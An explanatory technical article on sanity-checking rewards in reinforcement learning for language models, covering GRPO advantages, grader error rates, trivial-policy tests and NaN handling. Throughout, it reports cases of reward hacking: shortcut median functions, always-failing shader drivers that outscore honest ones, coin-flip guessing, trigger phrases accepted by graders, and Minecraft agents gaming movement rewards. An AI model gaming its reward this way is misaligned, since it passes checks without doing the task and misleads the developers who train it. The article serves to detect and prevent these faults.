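# Reward sanity checks in reinforcement learning: out-of-range scores, conflicting components, and universal perfect or zero scores

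## How does a reward become a training signal, and where can it go wrong?

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task, a program or a second model scores the attempt, and training software adjusts the model to make behaviour like the high-scoring attempts more likely. This score is the reward. Engineers have long used the method for robots and video games. They now also use it as a late stage in building language models that reason about mathematics and code, where a program can check the answer. Gupta and Joshi (2026) find in *Checking the Checkers* that most open reasoning models are trained this way.

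Nothing in the training procedure checks the reward. A wrong score is still a number, so the software uses it without an error message, and a run can go on for days while the model learns nothing or learns the wrong thing. A reward sanity check is a simple test of the scores. Three patterns commonly call for one: scores outside their expected range, component scores that contradict one another, and perfect or zero scores that spread to every attempt.

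The *policy* is the model being trained, viewed as a rule for choosing outputs or actions. A *rollout* is one complete attempt by the policy at a task. The *grader* is the program or model that scores a rollout, and the *environment* consists of the task, its tools and its grader.

### From rollout to update

Suppose the task is to write a Python function that returns the median of a list of numbers. The policy produces a *group* of rollouts for it, often eight or sixteen, each with reasoning followed by code. The trainer caps their length, and a rollout that hits the cap stops in the middle of the program. *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026), a practitioner's self-published account of his own runs, describes an arithmetic puzzle on which a cap of 256 tokens (words or pieces of words) cut off every rollout, so none could pass the check. With a cap of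 1,024, only about 3% were cut off, and the reward reached 2.96 out of roughly 3.

Software then has to find the answer in the text. If it takes the last block of code, and the policy wrote the median function first and a usage example second, the grader receives the example. Verma found a similar fault when he evaluated a model on school mathematics. The model's reasoning filled a 512-token budget before it reached the final answer, so a fallback rule picked up an intermediate number, which made the model look broken. The model scored 90.5% with a longer budget, the lengthy reasoning mode off and a rule that accepted only answers in the agreed box.

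Next the grader runs the function against hidden tests. If the sandbox that executes the code fails to start, and the grader catches the exception and returns 0, the log shows a *false zero*, a failure that the policy didn't cause. Gupta and Joshi, whose survey covers 58 studies of grader errors, add that a policy with access to the grader's files can alter the grader.

The test result is often one *reward component* among several. For example, the tests might give 1 if all pass and 0 otherwise, while a second component gives 1 if the code is in the requested format. The model can then get the format reward even when its code fails the tests. Verma describes how the format score climbs to 1 while accuracy stays near zero, which makes the total look like progress.

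The trainer combines the components in a weighted sum, here 0.9 for the tests and 0.1 for the format. A correct, well-formatted program earns 1.0 and a wrong, well-formatted one earns 0.1, so the *expected range* of the total is 0 to 1. If the format grader scores out of ten instead, the wrong program earns 0.1 × 10 = 1.0, and the correct one earns 1.9.

Many trainers clip the total, raising any value below 0 to 0 and lowering any value above 1 to 1. In this case, clipping makes the problem worse. Both programs now score exactly 1.0, so an out-of-range score has become a universal perfect score. A log that records only clipped totals also omits the 1.9 that would have exposed the mistake.

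The trainer uses the totals to compute an *advantage* for each rollout, which measures how much better or worse it scored than the rest of its group. The update raises the probability of the tokens in rollouts with a positive advantage and lowers it for those with a negative one. The trainer limits how far any one probability can move, typically to about 20% per step, so that a single batch can't wreck the policy. This limit is also called clipping, but it is unrelated to reward clipping. In Verma's set-up, as in many others, a separate program generates the rollouts, and the trainer has to send it the new weights after every update. If that transfer fails, the next rollouts come from an outdated policy, and the failure doesn't show up in the loss.

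### The group-relative advantage

Older methods trained a second network to predict how much reward a task would yield, and compared each rollout with the prediction. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), the method behind most of the language-model runs discussed here, uses the group's own average instead:

$$A = \frac{r - \text{group mean}}{\text{group standard deviation}}$$

Here r is the reward of one rollout. Three groups of four rollouts show how it behaves.

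| Rewards | Mean | Standard deviation | Advantages |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| 0, 1, 0, 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −1, +1, −1, +1 |

In the first two rows, the formula gives zero divided by zero, so implementations add a tiny constant to the denominator to make the result zero. The reward therefore produces no update when every attempt fails or every attempt succeeds, because no attempt scored better or worse than the others. Some training systems, such as the one in *DAPO* (2025), discard these *unanimous groups* before the update. Other terms in the training objective, such as a penalty for drifting from the starting model, can still move the weights a little, so movement in the loss curve is poor evidence that the reward is having any effect.

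In *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, Bay and Yearick (2026) prove that when scores are 0 or 1, the update from one task exactly equals the contrast between its successful and failed rollouts, multiplied by the standard deviation of its scores. With k successes among G rollouts, that standard deviation is √(k(G − k))/G. For a group of eight, it is 0.5 when half the rollouts succeed, 0.33 when one succeeds, and 0 when all succeed or all fail. The proof covers the first update after sampling and omits the drift penalty.

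When rewards have several components, dividing by the standard deviation can make a tiny difference in a minor component count as much as a large difference in the main one. The group [0, 0, 0, 0.001] gets almost exactly the same advantages as [0, 0, 0, 1], about −0.58 for the first three rollouts and +1.73 for the last. So if all four median functions fail their tests and one earns a thousandth of a point for brevity, the trainer pushes towards brevity about as hard as it would have pushed towards a correct program. A variant called Dr. GRPO omits the division, so the advantages in this case stay small.

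### How often unanimous groups occur by chance

Let each of G rollouts succeed independently with probability p. All of them succeed with probability $p^G$, and all of them fail with probability $(1-p)^G$. The two outcomes exclude each other, so the chance of a unanimous group is their sum:

$$P(\text{unanimous}) = p^G + (1-p)^G$$

| Success rate p | G = 8 | G = 16 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 0.8% | 0.003% |
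| 0.6 | 1.7% | 0.03% |
| 0.9 | 43% | 19% |
| 0.95 | 66% | 44% |
| 0.99 | 92% | 85% |

The values for 0.1 and 0.9 are the same, as are those for 0.05 and 0.95, because the formula treats success and failure alike.

It is therefore normal for many groups to be unanimous, at least when tasks vary in difficulty. Bay and Yearick applied the formula to Big-Math, a collection of 215,608 mathematics problems with 64 recorded attempts at each by the language model Llama-3.1-8B. With groups of eight, 44% of the problems would give no signal. Drawing groups directly from the recorded attempts gave 43%. Larger groups help only up to a point, since the model had solved 4.0% of the problems on none of its attempts and 7.2% on all of them. These figures describe one fixed model, and in a live run the share of unanimous groups changes as the policy improves.

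The formula also shows why the mean reward is not enough to judge whether a run is still learning. With groups of eight and a success rate of 0.6 on every task, the mean is 0.6, only 1.7% of groups are unanimous, and nearly all groups contribute to learning. If the policy instead always solves 60% of the tasks and never solves the other 40%, the mean is still 0.6, but every group is unanimous and learning has stopped.

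Counting unanimous groups distinguishes these two runs but doesn't identify the cause. The 40% of tasks with only zeros may be too hard, or their sandbox may crash every time.

### Four explanations for the same number

When every rollout in a batch scores 1, the code may be at fault, as when the clipped format score gave right and wrong programs the same total. The tasks may be so easy that the policy could solve them before training began. The policy may be earning its reward without doing the intended task, which is called *reward hacking*. Or training may have worked, and the policy has learned to solve nearly every task it gets, which is called *saturation*.

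A batch of zeros also needs explaining, but reward hacking is seldom the cause, since a hack by definition earns reward. The 256-token length cap was a fault in the setup. In another of Verma's runs, the reward stayed at exactly 0.000 for 156 steps, but he found no bug. He had chosen a task the model could never do, so no rollout succeeded and the trainer had nothing to reinforce.

A code fault and reward hacking can involve the same defect in the grader. The difference is whether the policy's behaviour has shifted to exploit that defect. A sandbox that crashes at random gives wrong scores whatever the policy writes. But suppose the task is to find the median of a list, and the hidden tests use only lists that are already sorted. A program that returns the middle element without sorting passes them all. The scores are correct and the defect is invisible as long as the policy writes programs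 that sort, but the scores become wrong when it stops sorting.

It is useful to distinguish these explanations because they call for different responses. Verma describes reward curves that flattened in the same way for two different reasons. On a set of grade-school problems, the policy levelled off at 94–95% because it had little left to gain, and the sensible response was to stop training. In other runs, the curve flattened because most groups had become unanimous while many problems remained unsolved, and in that case he recommends changing the reward.

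### Why optimisation makes grader errors grow

In an exam, a marking error affects one mark. In training it also changes the answers that come afterwards. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, describe the process with an equation that biologists use for natural selection:

$$\dot{p}_i = p_i\,(f_i - \bar{f})$$

Here $p_i$ is the share of the policy's outputs that belong to type i, $f_i$ is the average advantage of that type, and $\bar{f}$ is the average over all types. Any type that scores above average gains share, whether or not its outputs merit the score.

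If one rollout in a group of eight passes by using the earlier shortcut, the median function that does not sort, and the other seven fail, its advantage is +2.65 and each of the others gets −0.38. Training therefore strongly reinforces the exploit while it is rare. As the exploit spreads, more rollouts in each group pass and the reinforcement weakens. Once all eight use it, every advantage is zero, so there is no training signal to move the policy away from it. A successful hack therefore tends to end in universal perfect scores, as does learning to solve the task properly.

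In the model of Rad and colleagues, when several kinds of correct output earn the same reward, the one that was most common at the start displaces the rest. The same logic should apply to a shortcut that the grader scores the same as a correct program. If the policy produces the shortcut more often than the real solution, training should replace the solution with the shortcut, even though correct programs also pass the tests.

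If the grader makes random errors that the policy cannot steer towards, the effect in this model depends on how often the grader accepts good outputs minus how often it accepts bad ones. While the difference is positive, the policy still improves, but more slowly. At zero the policy drifts, and below zero it gets worse with training. Rad and colleagues trained a small language model on Python tasks with artificially corrupted rewards and saw the change from improvement to decline where they had predicted it.

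Gupta and Joshi similarly conclude from their 58 studies that the structure of an error matters more than its frequency. In one experiment they report, a model trained with inverted rewards on 40% of the questions still reached 72% on a mathematics test, compared with 76% with clean rewards. A different model collapsed at 30%, so this tolerance is unreliable. In an experiment by Egashira and colleagues, the grader wrongly accepted arithmetic responses that contained the trigger "python". Accuracy ended at 0.6%, compared with 85.6% with a clean grader, but a trigger that worked only half the time did not spread.

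The concern predates this kind of language-model training. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) pointed out that, for the system being trained, a bug in the reward is part of how the environment works, and exploiting it is as valid a strategy as any other. They proposed remedies including capping the reward, combining several rewards, and adding "trip wires", deliberate weaknesses that raise an alarm when the system exploits them. They also noted that a cap would not stop a cleaning robot from shutting its eyes to earn its ordinary reward for seeing no mess, that several rewards can all fail on the same behaviour, and that a capable enough system might recognise a trip wire and avoid it while doing harm elsewhere.

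## Which reward faults can be found before training starts?

In most checks before a training run, someone submits attempts whose quality they already know and compares the scores with the ones those attempts deserve. For example, the hidden tests for the median task use only sorted lists. This can be found without a trained policy by submitting a function that returns the middle element without sorting, which passes even though it is wrong for unsorted lists.

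| Attempt | Example for the median task | Score it should get | Likely fault if it gets another score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Empty | No code at all | 0 | The grader counts a missing answer, or an unchanged environment, as success |
| Constant | A function that always returns 0 | About 0 | One expected answer dominates the test cases |
| Random | A function that returns a random element of the list | About 0, once the scoring allows for luck | The scoring formula pays for guessing |
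| Near miss | The middle element, without sorting | 0, or clearly below full marks if the grader gives partial credit | Too few tests, too loose a tolerance, or a grader that reads the wrong part of the answer |
| Reference | A function that somebody knows to be correct | Full marks | A wrong answer key, an over-strict format rule or a broken sandbox |

A *trivial policy* gives only empty, constant or random answers. The table covers only the hidden tests. If the reward has several components, each needs its own expected score. In the earlier example, the constant function should receive the 0.1 for correct formatting.

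### Empty answers, near misses and reference solutions

An empty answer can pass a task when the correct outcome is no change. The benchmark tau-bench has a language model act as a customer-service agent for an airline or a shop. Its grader compares the final state of the company's database with the correct state, and on some tasks also checks for required text in the agent's replies. If a customer wants a refund on a non-refundable ticket, the agent should look up the booking and refuse, which leaves the database unchanged. An agent that does nothing also leaves it unchanged, so it can pass too. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) reports that an agent that returned immediately passed 38% of the airline tasks and 6.0% of the retail tasks. Repeated attempts don't expose such an agent, because it passes the same tasks every time. tau-bench is an evaluation,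 but if the airline tasks and a grader like this were used for training, doing nothing would be rewarded on the same 38% of tasks.

Graders that are themselves language models need testing with extra kinds of empty answers. Gupta and Joshi report a study in which researchers submitted single symbols and stock phrases that usually open a chain of reasoning, with no answer after them. Llama-3-70B, used as the judge, approved 80.6% of these on average, and OpenAI's o1 approved 6.0%. Both models are old, but the test is easy to repeat on a newer judge. The study did not find that larger judges were reliably better at rejecting such answers.

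Near misses are harder to think of, but software can generate some of them. Ray (2026), in *Before the Model Learns the Bug*, generates flawed answers by rule (a contradictory second answer, a duplicate field, a program that prints the expected text instead of returning it) and sends each to two graders, one strict and one with planted bugs. Every answer that only the buggy grader accepts points to a missing check. The buggy mathematics grader took the first number anywhere in the response and passed 100 of 120 wrong answers. Requiring a marked final answer cut that to 28. A check for contradictory answers rejected none of those 28, while a tighter numerical tolerance rejected them all. Because Ray planted the bugs, these rates don't measure how common such bugs are.

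Ray also ran three existing open-source checkers. One of them, math-verify, accepted 10 of 60 wrong answers. All ten had the right value in the prose but no marked final answer, so whether accepting them is a fault depends on what the prompt asked for. A second tool, jsonschema, accepted none of 80 invalid tool calls, but it had failed to parse any of them, and a grader that rejects everything will pass any test made only of wrong answers.

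Reference solutions catch graders that reject correct answers. They are most useful when they cover every form a correct answer might take, since a checker that compares strings may treat 1/2 and 0.5 as different. In an audit that Gupta and Joshi describe, four configurations of widely used mathematics checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of reference answers rewritten in mathematically identical forms. Tests can also be wrong. When a language model wrote replacement tests for leaky programming tasks, 61.9% were defective and rejected the known correct patch.

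Submitting the same reference solution many times also helps catch intermittent failures. A sandbox that fails on 3% of calls has a 97% chance of passing a single trial and about a 5% chance of passing 100 in a row.

### Comparing rankings when there is no correct answer

Driving has no reference solution, and a reward that adds up progress, comfort and collisions has no obvious maximum, but people can still tell which of two drives was better. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) starts from such judgments and sets out eight sanity checks. It treats failing any of the first four as a flaw in the reward and failing any of the others as a warning.

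| Check | What to look for |
| --- | --- |
| 1. Unsafe reward shaping | Reward for behaviour that usually helps, such as keeping to the middle of the lane, mixed in with reward for outcomes |
| 2. Preference orderings | Two drives that people rank one way and the reward ranks the other way |
| 3. Indifference points | A tolerance for risk that people would not accept |
| 4. Learnable loopholes | Bad behaviour in trained policies that the reward encourages |
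| 5. Missing attributes | Outcomes that matter to people but do not affect the reward |
| 6. Redundant attributes | One outcome that counts twice |
| 7. Trial-and-error design | A reward that its designers tuned until a particular learner behaved well |
| 8. Incomplete specification | No stated reward function, end condition, discount factor or time step |

The second check needs only two imagined drives, one in which the car crashes halfway to its destination and one in which it stays parked. Nearly everyone would prefer the parked car. Suppose the reward gives 1 point per kilometre on a 10 km trip and deducts 3 for a collision. The crash then scores 5 − 3 = 2 points and the parked car scores 0, so the reward ranks them in the wrong order.

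Raising the penalty to 10 points fixes the ranking, because the crash now earns −5. The third check asks how much risk the new reward tolerates. Let s be the share of trips that succeed, with the rest ending in a crash halfway. Driving and staying parked earn the same on average when

$$10s - 5(1 - s) = 0, \qquad s = \tfrac{1}{3}.$$

Under this reward, a car that completes slightly more than one trip in three should drive. The break-even point is 10 km per collision, because each kilometre adds one point and each collision subtracts 10. To raise the break-even point to 100,000 km per collision, the penalty would have to be 100,000 points.

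Knox and colleagues applied the checks to 19 publications on reinforcement learning for autonomous driving. They are confident that 13 of the rewards included shaping, meaning extra reward for behaviour that the designers expected to help. One reward penalised lane changes, which would discourage a car from moving away from an erratic pedestrian. Some methods add shaping without changing which policies are best, but they define the shaping separately from the true reward. The researchers closely examined eight of the 13 papers, and none described that separation.

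The survey had enough detail to compute totals for the two imagined drives in nine papers. Seven of the nine rewards gave the crash a higher total than the parked car. The other two ranked the drives correctly but still favoured driving when the risk of a crash was too high. For comparison, Knox and colleagues estimated how often a drunk American driver aged 16 or 17 crashes. Even the strictest of the nine rewards would have favoured driving over staying parked for a policy that crashed about 2,000 times as often. One of the nine came from a racing game, where real-world standards don't apply.

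Designers use lenient penalties because the policy crashes constantly early in training, and under a realistic penalty it may learn never to move. Knox and colleagues acknowledge this problem but disagree with the solution. They suggest starting from a policy that already drives reasonably well, or choosing the true penalty at the outset and scaling up to it during training, so that the final reward is the intended one.

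Only the fourth check depends on a trained policy, and it is hard to replace by reading the code. *Auto MC-Reward* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2023) used GPT-4 to write reward functions for Minecraft and a second GPT-4 component to review each one, up to three times before training, for code errors and misunderstandings of the task. The trained agent still earned its reward for moving around by going back and forth. When a later version penalised lava in the field of view, the agent looked up or down, which removed the lava from view and stopped it from exploring. Once someone thinks of a loophole like this, they can confirm it without training by writing down the rollout and comparing its total reward with that of the same rollout without the bad behaviour.

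### Scores that pay for guessing

A constant answer can score well when most test cases have the same expected outcome. In *Avalon-M1*, Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026) trained teams of language-model agents on 147 environments. One task was to write a graphics driver, which among other things has to compile shaders, the small programs that control how a scene is drawn. In 93% of the visible compilation tests, the correct result was a failure to compile. Drivers whose compile function always failed took the top three places, with scores of 0.71 to 0.76. About 80% of each score, or roughly 0.6, came from always failing, while the best honest driver scored 0.37 in total. In another task, a WebAssembly interpreter that printed "error" for every program got 75% of the best honest score, and many rollouts ended with exactly that score.

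The team audited its environments before the run, but says that many kinds of fault first turned up in rollouts. It could have found the always-failing driver before the run, since anyone could have written one and submitted it.

Random answers exposed a subtler mistake. A cryptography task used test vectors, which are inputs that a correct program must either accept as valid or reject as invalid. To stop a program from accepting everything, the scoring formula multiplied two pass rates within each category of vectors:

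$$\text{score} = a \times b$$

Here a is the share of valid vectors that the program accepts and b is the share of invalid vectors that it rejects. A program that accepts everything gets 1 × 0 = 0, as intended. But a program that flips a coin for each vector gets ½ × ½ = ¼ of the available points in every category. Zarov and colleagues simulated this coin-flipping program and found it would have scored about 12,200. A partial reference implementation scored 1,500, presumably because it handled only some of the categories.

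Their main repair is chance-corrected credit, which sets the score of any guessing strategy to zero. For accept-or-reject tasks they use Youden's J, a statistic from medical testing:

$$J = a + b - 1 = a - (1 - b)$$

In its second form, J is the rate at which the program accepts valid inputs minus the rate at which it accepts invalid ones. A program that ignores the input accepts both at the same rate, whether that rate is 0, ½ or 1, so its J is zero on average, while a perfect program gets 1.

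J can also reverse a misleading comparison. In the shader tests, 7% of cases should compile, so a driver that rejects every shader would be correct 93% of the time. A driver that compiles 90% of the good shaders and rejects 80% of the bad ones would be correct only about 81% of the time, but its J would be 0.7, compared with 0 for the driver that rejects everything.

The correction is exact only on average. With ten valid and ten invalid vectors, the J score from guessing by coin flip has a standard deviation of about 0.22. If the trainer clips negative scores to zero, they no longer offset the positive ones, and guessing earns about 0.09 on average. Larger test sets reduce this average, and keeping the negative scores brings it back to zero.

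Other tasks need different baselines. Some of the regression tasks in Avalon-M1 gave high scores for predicting the average every time. For example, predicting the average might have an error of 10, while an excellent model has an error of 2. If the scale runs from 0 points at an error of 20 to 1 point at an error of 2, predicting the average earns 0.56 points. If the scale starts at an error of 10 instead, it earns 0. In a chemistry task, the policy had to name the ingredients of a given molecule, and the grader measured their similarity to the true ones. Submitting the molecule itself scored 0.67, which was higher than the average score for honest but wrong answers. The list of trivial policies should therefore include repeating the input.

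When one submission is tested on many cases, Zarov and colleagues also multiply the credit for trivially easy cases by the pass rate on the others. If a program that does nothing passes 38% of cases and fails the rest, it earns 0.38 × 0 = 0. This would not help in tau-bench, where each rollout serves a single customer. The grader there would have to check for something an idle agent doesn't do, such as explaining the refusal.

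The team added permanent tests to check that a program scores approximately zero if it always passes, always fails, returns nothing or returns a constant. They had to fix the scores of such programs in 16 environment repositories.

### From error rates to an expected mean

Youden's J can also describe the grader. Suppose that a grader accepts right answers at rate T and wrong answers at rate F, and that the policy answers correctly with probability p. The right answers contribute pT to the mean reward and the wrong ones contribute (1 − p)F, so

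$$\text{mean reward} = pT + (1-p)F = F + p\,(T - F).$$

The difference T − F is the grader's J. In the model of Rad and colleagues, J determines whether training improves the policy, leaves it drifting or makes it worse. In the equation, J is the slope of the mean reward with respect to p. In group-relative training, the average advantage of a right answer exceeds that of a wrong one by J divided by the standard deviation of the rewards.

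Estimating T and F requires a hand-labelled sample of answers. If the grader accepts 70 of 100 right answers and 10 of 100 wrong ones, then T = 0.7, F = 0.1 and J = 0.6. A policy that is always wrong will have a mean reward of 0.1, and one that is always right will have a mean of 0.7. The mean should therefore fall between 0.1 and 0.7, even though each score is 0 or 1.

A mean near 1 is then suspect. Solving the equation for p gives a success rate of 50% for a logged mean of 0.4, but an impossible 133% for a mean of 0.9. Chance can't explain the excess, because it typically moves the mean of a batch of 512 independent rollouts by only about 0.02. A mean well below 0.1 is also odd and suggests that the grader has stopped working.

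*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (2025) describes rule-based checkers that reject correct answers and language-model judges that accept wrong ones. Gupta and Joshi report error rates for one of each on the mathematics benchmark MATH-500. The rule-based checker rejected 10.4% of correct answers and accepted no wrong ones, so its expected reward ranges from 0 to 0.90 and its J is 0.90. The language-model judge rejected 16.2% of correct answers and accepted 33.6% of wrong ones, so its expected reward ranges from 0.34 to 0.84 and its J is 0.50. With that judge, a policy that never solved a problem would still get a mean reward of about a third.

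Even when J is positive, most of the reward can go to wrong answers. If the policy solves a task 1% of the time, the grader with T = 0.7 and F = 0.1 accepts 7 right rollouts and 99 wrong ones out of every 1,000, so 93% of the rewarded rollouts are wrong. On average, training still pushes the policy towards right answers, because each is seven times as likely to earn the reward as a wrong one, but the signal is weak and noisy.

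The Python experiment by Rad and colleagues shows how much accuracy the model loses as J falls. They flipped a trusted grader's verdicts at fixed rates, with 10,239 training tasks and five runs per setting. The three-billion-parameter model solved about 12.8% of the validation tasks at the start.

| J | T | F | Tasks solved after training |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.0 | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 18.6% |
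| 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.0 | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 1.0 | 0.7 | 14.6% |
| 0.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.16% |

Accuracy in these runs didn't depend on J alone. In the two rows with J = 0.3, accepting wrong answers lowered accuracy more than rejecting right ones did. Part of the drop in the last row may come from the software, which gave zero to rollouts that ran too long. The theory predicts that all runs with a positive J would eventually reach the same accuracy, but these runs were too short to test that.

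### When the policy changes the error rates

All of this assumes that T and F stay fixed whatever the policy writes. The experiment kept them fixed by flipping verdicts at random. A real grader makes mistakes on particular kinds of answer, and training changes how often the policy gives those answers.

Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, used arithmetic problems and a grader that wrongly accepted any answer within a set relative distance of the true one. F rose to nearly 1 by about step 50. Almost every rollout then earned the reward, and accuracy stalled below the level reached with a clean grader. They then limited the accepted wrong answers to one side of the true value, either above or below. This grader made fewer mistakes at the start, but the policy ended up worse, probably because the reward now pushed its answers in one direction.

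A bad initial J can also mislead, because the policy may still improve. In another run, the grader rejected every correct answer written in English, so T and J both started close to zero. One model learned to answer in Chinese, and its accuracy then improved, though later than usual. A mean above the expected range is therefore also ambiguous. The policy may have found wrong answers that the grader accepts, which raises F, or learned to write right answers in a form that the grader accepts, which raises T. Distinguishing the two requires independent labels for a sample of rewarded rollouts.

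Some effects of a faulty reward can be predicted before training. Egashira and colleagues sampled the untrained model and measured two things about each phrase that might trigger a wrong acceptance: how often it already appeared, and whether answers containing it tended to be better or worse than the rest of their group. Rewarding a common phrase led to collapse if the phrase went with worse answers, and to a plateau if it went with better ones. Rare phrases that went with worse answers mostly died out. The method only works for triggers that someone has already thought of, so near-miss tests are still needed.

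Accidental defects may be milder than planted ones. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) reports training models from three families with naturally incomplete test suites. J stayed well above zero, and the share of wrong programs did not grow in any of the three families. But close to half of the reward granted because of gaps in the tests went to programs with real bugs, and these programs were concentrated on a few tasks.

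An average over tasks hides errors that are concentrated in a few of them. If J is 0.9 on 90 tasks and −0.2 on the other 10, the average is 0.79, which looks healthy even though the reward favours wrong programs on those 10 tasks. It is therefore useful to estimate error rates for each task, even roughly. Gupta and Joshi report that an audit of 16 sampled programs per task could predict where leaky tests would reward wrong code, and that repairing the 18 worst test suites removed about half of the wrongly rewarded programs.

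## What does a score outside its expected range mean?

The grader's error rates limit the range of the mean reward. Individual scores are also limited by the scoring formula, the task, and what honest solutions have scored so far.

| Source of the limit | Example | Usual explanation for a score beyond it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Formula | A pass rate lies between 0 and 1 | A unit, sign or weighting error in the code |
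| Task | A program cannot run faster than the hardware can do the arithmetic | An exploit or fault in the measurement, or sometimes a wrongly calculated limit |
| Honest solutions | The best honest compiler in one environment scored 289 | A real advance or a hack, which only inspection can settle |

The formula's limits are certain but often loose. Honest scores give a tighter limit, but a better solution can break it at any time.

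### What the formula allows

If a reward is a weighted sum with positive weights, its minimum is the weighted sum of its components' minimums, and its maximum is the weighted sum of their maximums. *INTELLECT-3* (2025) describes a training system that combines several reward functions into one reward using configurable weights. Changing a weight in that system changes the range of the total, so computing the limits from the configuration is safer than entering them by hand.

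Checking only the total can miss a fault. In the median task, the tests have a weight of 0.9 and the format has a weight of 0.1. If the format grader wrongly returns 5 for a program that fails its tests, the total is 0.5, which lies between 0 and 1. Checking the format component's range would catch the error. Comparing the total with a list of possible totals would also catch it, because with these weights, two components that are each 0 or 1 can only give a total of 0, 0.1, 0.9 or 1.

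Penalties can widen the range of scores more than a designer expects. The Avalon-M1 training run had a penalty of 0.1 per token for a turn with a malformed tool call. If the trainer adds these penalties to the total return, a 200-token turn with a malformed call lowers the return by 20 points, on tasks where a perfect solution may score only 1.

Unit errors are common enough to look for. Zarov and colleagues found unit scaling errors and swapped arguments when they audited rollouts. Fixes for misgraded and broken tasks, a category that also includes wrong reference answers and impossible tasks, were needed in 34 environment repositories. A range check catches most unit errors but can miss swapped arguments. If a grader divides the new running time by the old one instead of the reverse, a program that runs twice as fast scores 0.5 instead of 2, and both are plausible speed-up ratios.

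Whether a range check catches a sign error depends on the score. A pass rate with the wrong sign lies between −1 and 0, so the first program that passes a test exposes the mistake. A score that can honestly be positive or negative gives no such warning. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) describes a run in which this kind of score changed sign. The policy was supposed to continue pieces of text in a style that human labellers rated highly, and its reward combined a learned score r with a penalty for drifting from the starting model:

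$$\text{reward} = r - \beta k$$

Here k measures the drift and β sets the strength of the penalty. A change to the code reversed the sign of the reward. That reversal alone would give −r + βk, which rewards drift and usually produces incoherent text. But the bug also reversed the sign of the penalty. The two reversals seem to have cancelled for the drift term, leaving −r − βk, so the policy kept writing natural language while being trained to get the lowest ratings. The labellers were told to rate sexually explicit text very low, and the policy quickly learned to write nothing else, even when the prompt was innocent. The researchers were asleep and noticed only after training had finished. They suggest letting any labeller stop a run, as workers on a Toyota production line can stop the line by pulling a cord.

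A simple test would also catch this bug. After every code change, someone can run one good text and one bad text through the whole pipeline and confirm that the good one gets the higher reward. The test has to compare the rewards the trainer receives, because the sign can flip after the grader scores both texts correctly.

### One bad score in a group of eight

Suppose a grader that should return 0 or 1 scores a group of eight rollouts 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0 and 100. The mean is 12.9 and the standard deviation is 32.9, which gives the advantages in the second column.

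| Rollouts | Advantage from the raw scores | After clipping scores at 1 | With the faulty rollout left out |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Four wrong answers, score 0 | −0.39 | −1.00 | −0.87 |
| Three right answers, score 1 | −0.36 | +1.00 | +1.15 |
| One faulty score, 100 | +2.65 | +1.00 | – |

With the raw scores, the trainer pushes down the right answers almost as hard as the wrong ones. The gap between them is 0.03, compared with 2 after clipping. Dividing by the standard deviation limits the damage here. Dr. GRPO, the variant that skips this division, would give the right answers about −11.9 and the faulty rollout +87.1.

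Clipping a score that is too high brings it back into range, but it also makes a faulty rollout look correct. This is harmless if one branch of the grader reported 100% as 100. If the score came from a corrupted field or an exploit, the trainer reinforces a bad rollout as strongly as a real solution. The software should therefore compare the raw score with the expected range and save it before clipping.

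Excluding the rollout is safer while the cause is unknown, but it can bias training. For example, if only long programs trigger the fault, the policy stops getting feedback on long programs.

A common rule for spotting outliers flags any value more than three standard deviations from the mean. Within a group of eight, this rule can never fire. Let one score lie a distance d above the mean of a group of size G. Deviations from a mean add up to zero, so the other G − 1 scores must lie a total of d below it. Their squared deviations have the smallest sum when all of them are equally far below, and that sum is d²/(G − 1). The variance therefore satisfies

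$$\sigma^2 \ge \frac{1}{G}\left(d^2 + \frac{d^2}{G-1}\right) = \frac{d^2}{G-1}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \frac{d}{\sigma} \le \sqrt{G-1}.$$

For a group of eight, the limit is √7, or about 2.65, and the score of 100 gets an advantage just below it. A score of a million would get the same advantage to two decimal places. The rule can't flag any score in a group smaller than 11. In a group of 16 the limit is 3.87, but if two faulty scores are equally large, each can lie at most 2.65 standard deviations from the mean, so the rule misses both.

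The advantage also can't distinguish this fault from a lone honest success in a group of eight, which gets +2.65 as well.

Using the median instead of the mean helps in this example. The median of the eight scores is 0.5 and their typical distance from it is also 0.5, so the score of 100 lies 199 typical distances away. But when seven rollouts score 0 and one scores 1, the median and the typical distance are both 0, and the rule flags the only success. A fixed limit from the scoring formula avoids both problems because it doesn't depend on the other rollouts.

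### Infinite scores and scores that are not numbers

Some calculations have no ordinary result, and software then returns infinity or NaN, short for "not a number". A pass rate can become NaN when no tests ran, since many numerical libraries return NaN for zero divided by zero. One NaN score in a group makes the mean, the standard deviation and all eight advantages NaN. If the trainer applies that update, the model's weights can become NaN too, and the run has to restart from an earlier copy. An infinite score has the same effect, because the formula subtracts infinity from infinity, which gives NaN.

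A range check can miss NaN, depending on how it is written, because every greater-than or less-than comparison with NaN is false. A check that raises an alarm when a score is below 0 or above 1 misses NaN, while a check that accepts a score only if it is at least 0 and at most 1 rejects it. The safeguard for groups with identical scores can have the same gap. The method in *Function-Structured Reinforcement Learning with Executable Verifiers for Mathematical Reasoning* (2026) sets every advantage to zero when the standard deviation is below 10⁻⁸. If the standard deviation is NaN, that condition is false, so the formula would produce NaN advantages unless another check prevented it.

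Clipping can turn NaN into a perfect score. In Python, `max(0, min(1, r))` returns 1 when r is NaN, while `max(0, min(r, 1))` returns 0, even though the two expressions give the same result for every ordinary number. Deliberately replacing NaN with zero records a missing measurement as a failed attempt.

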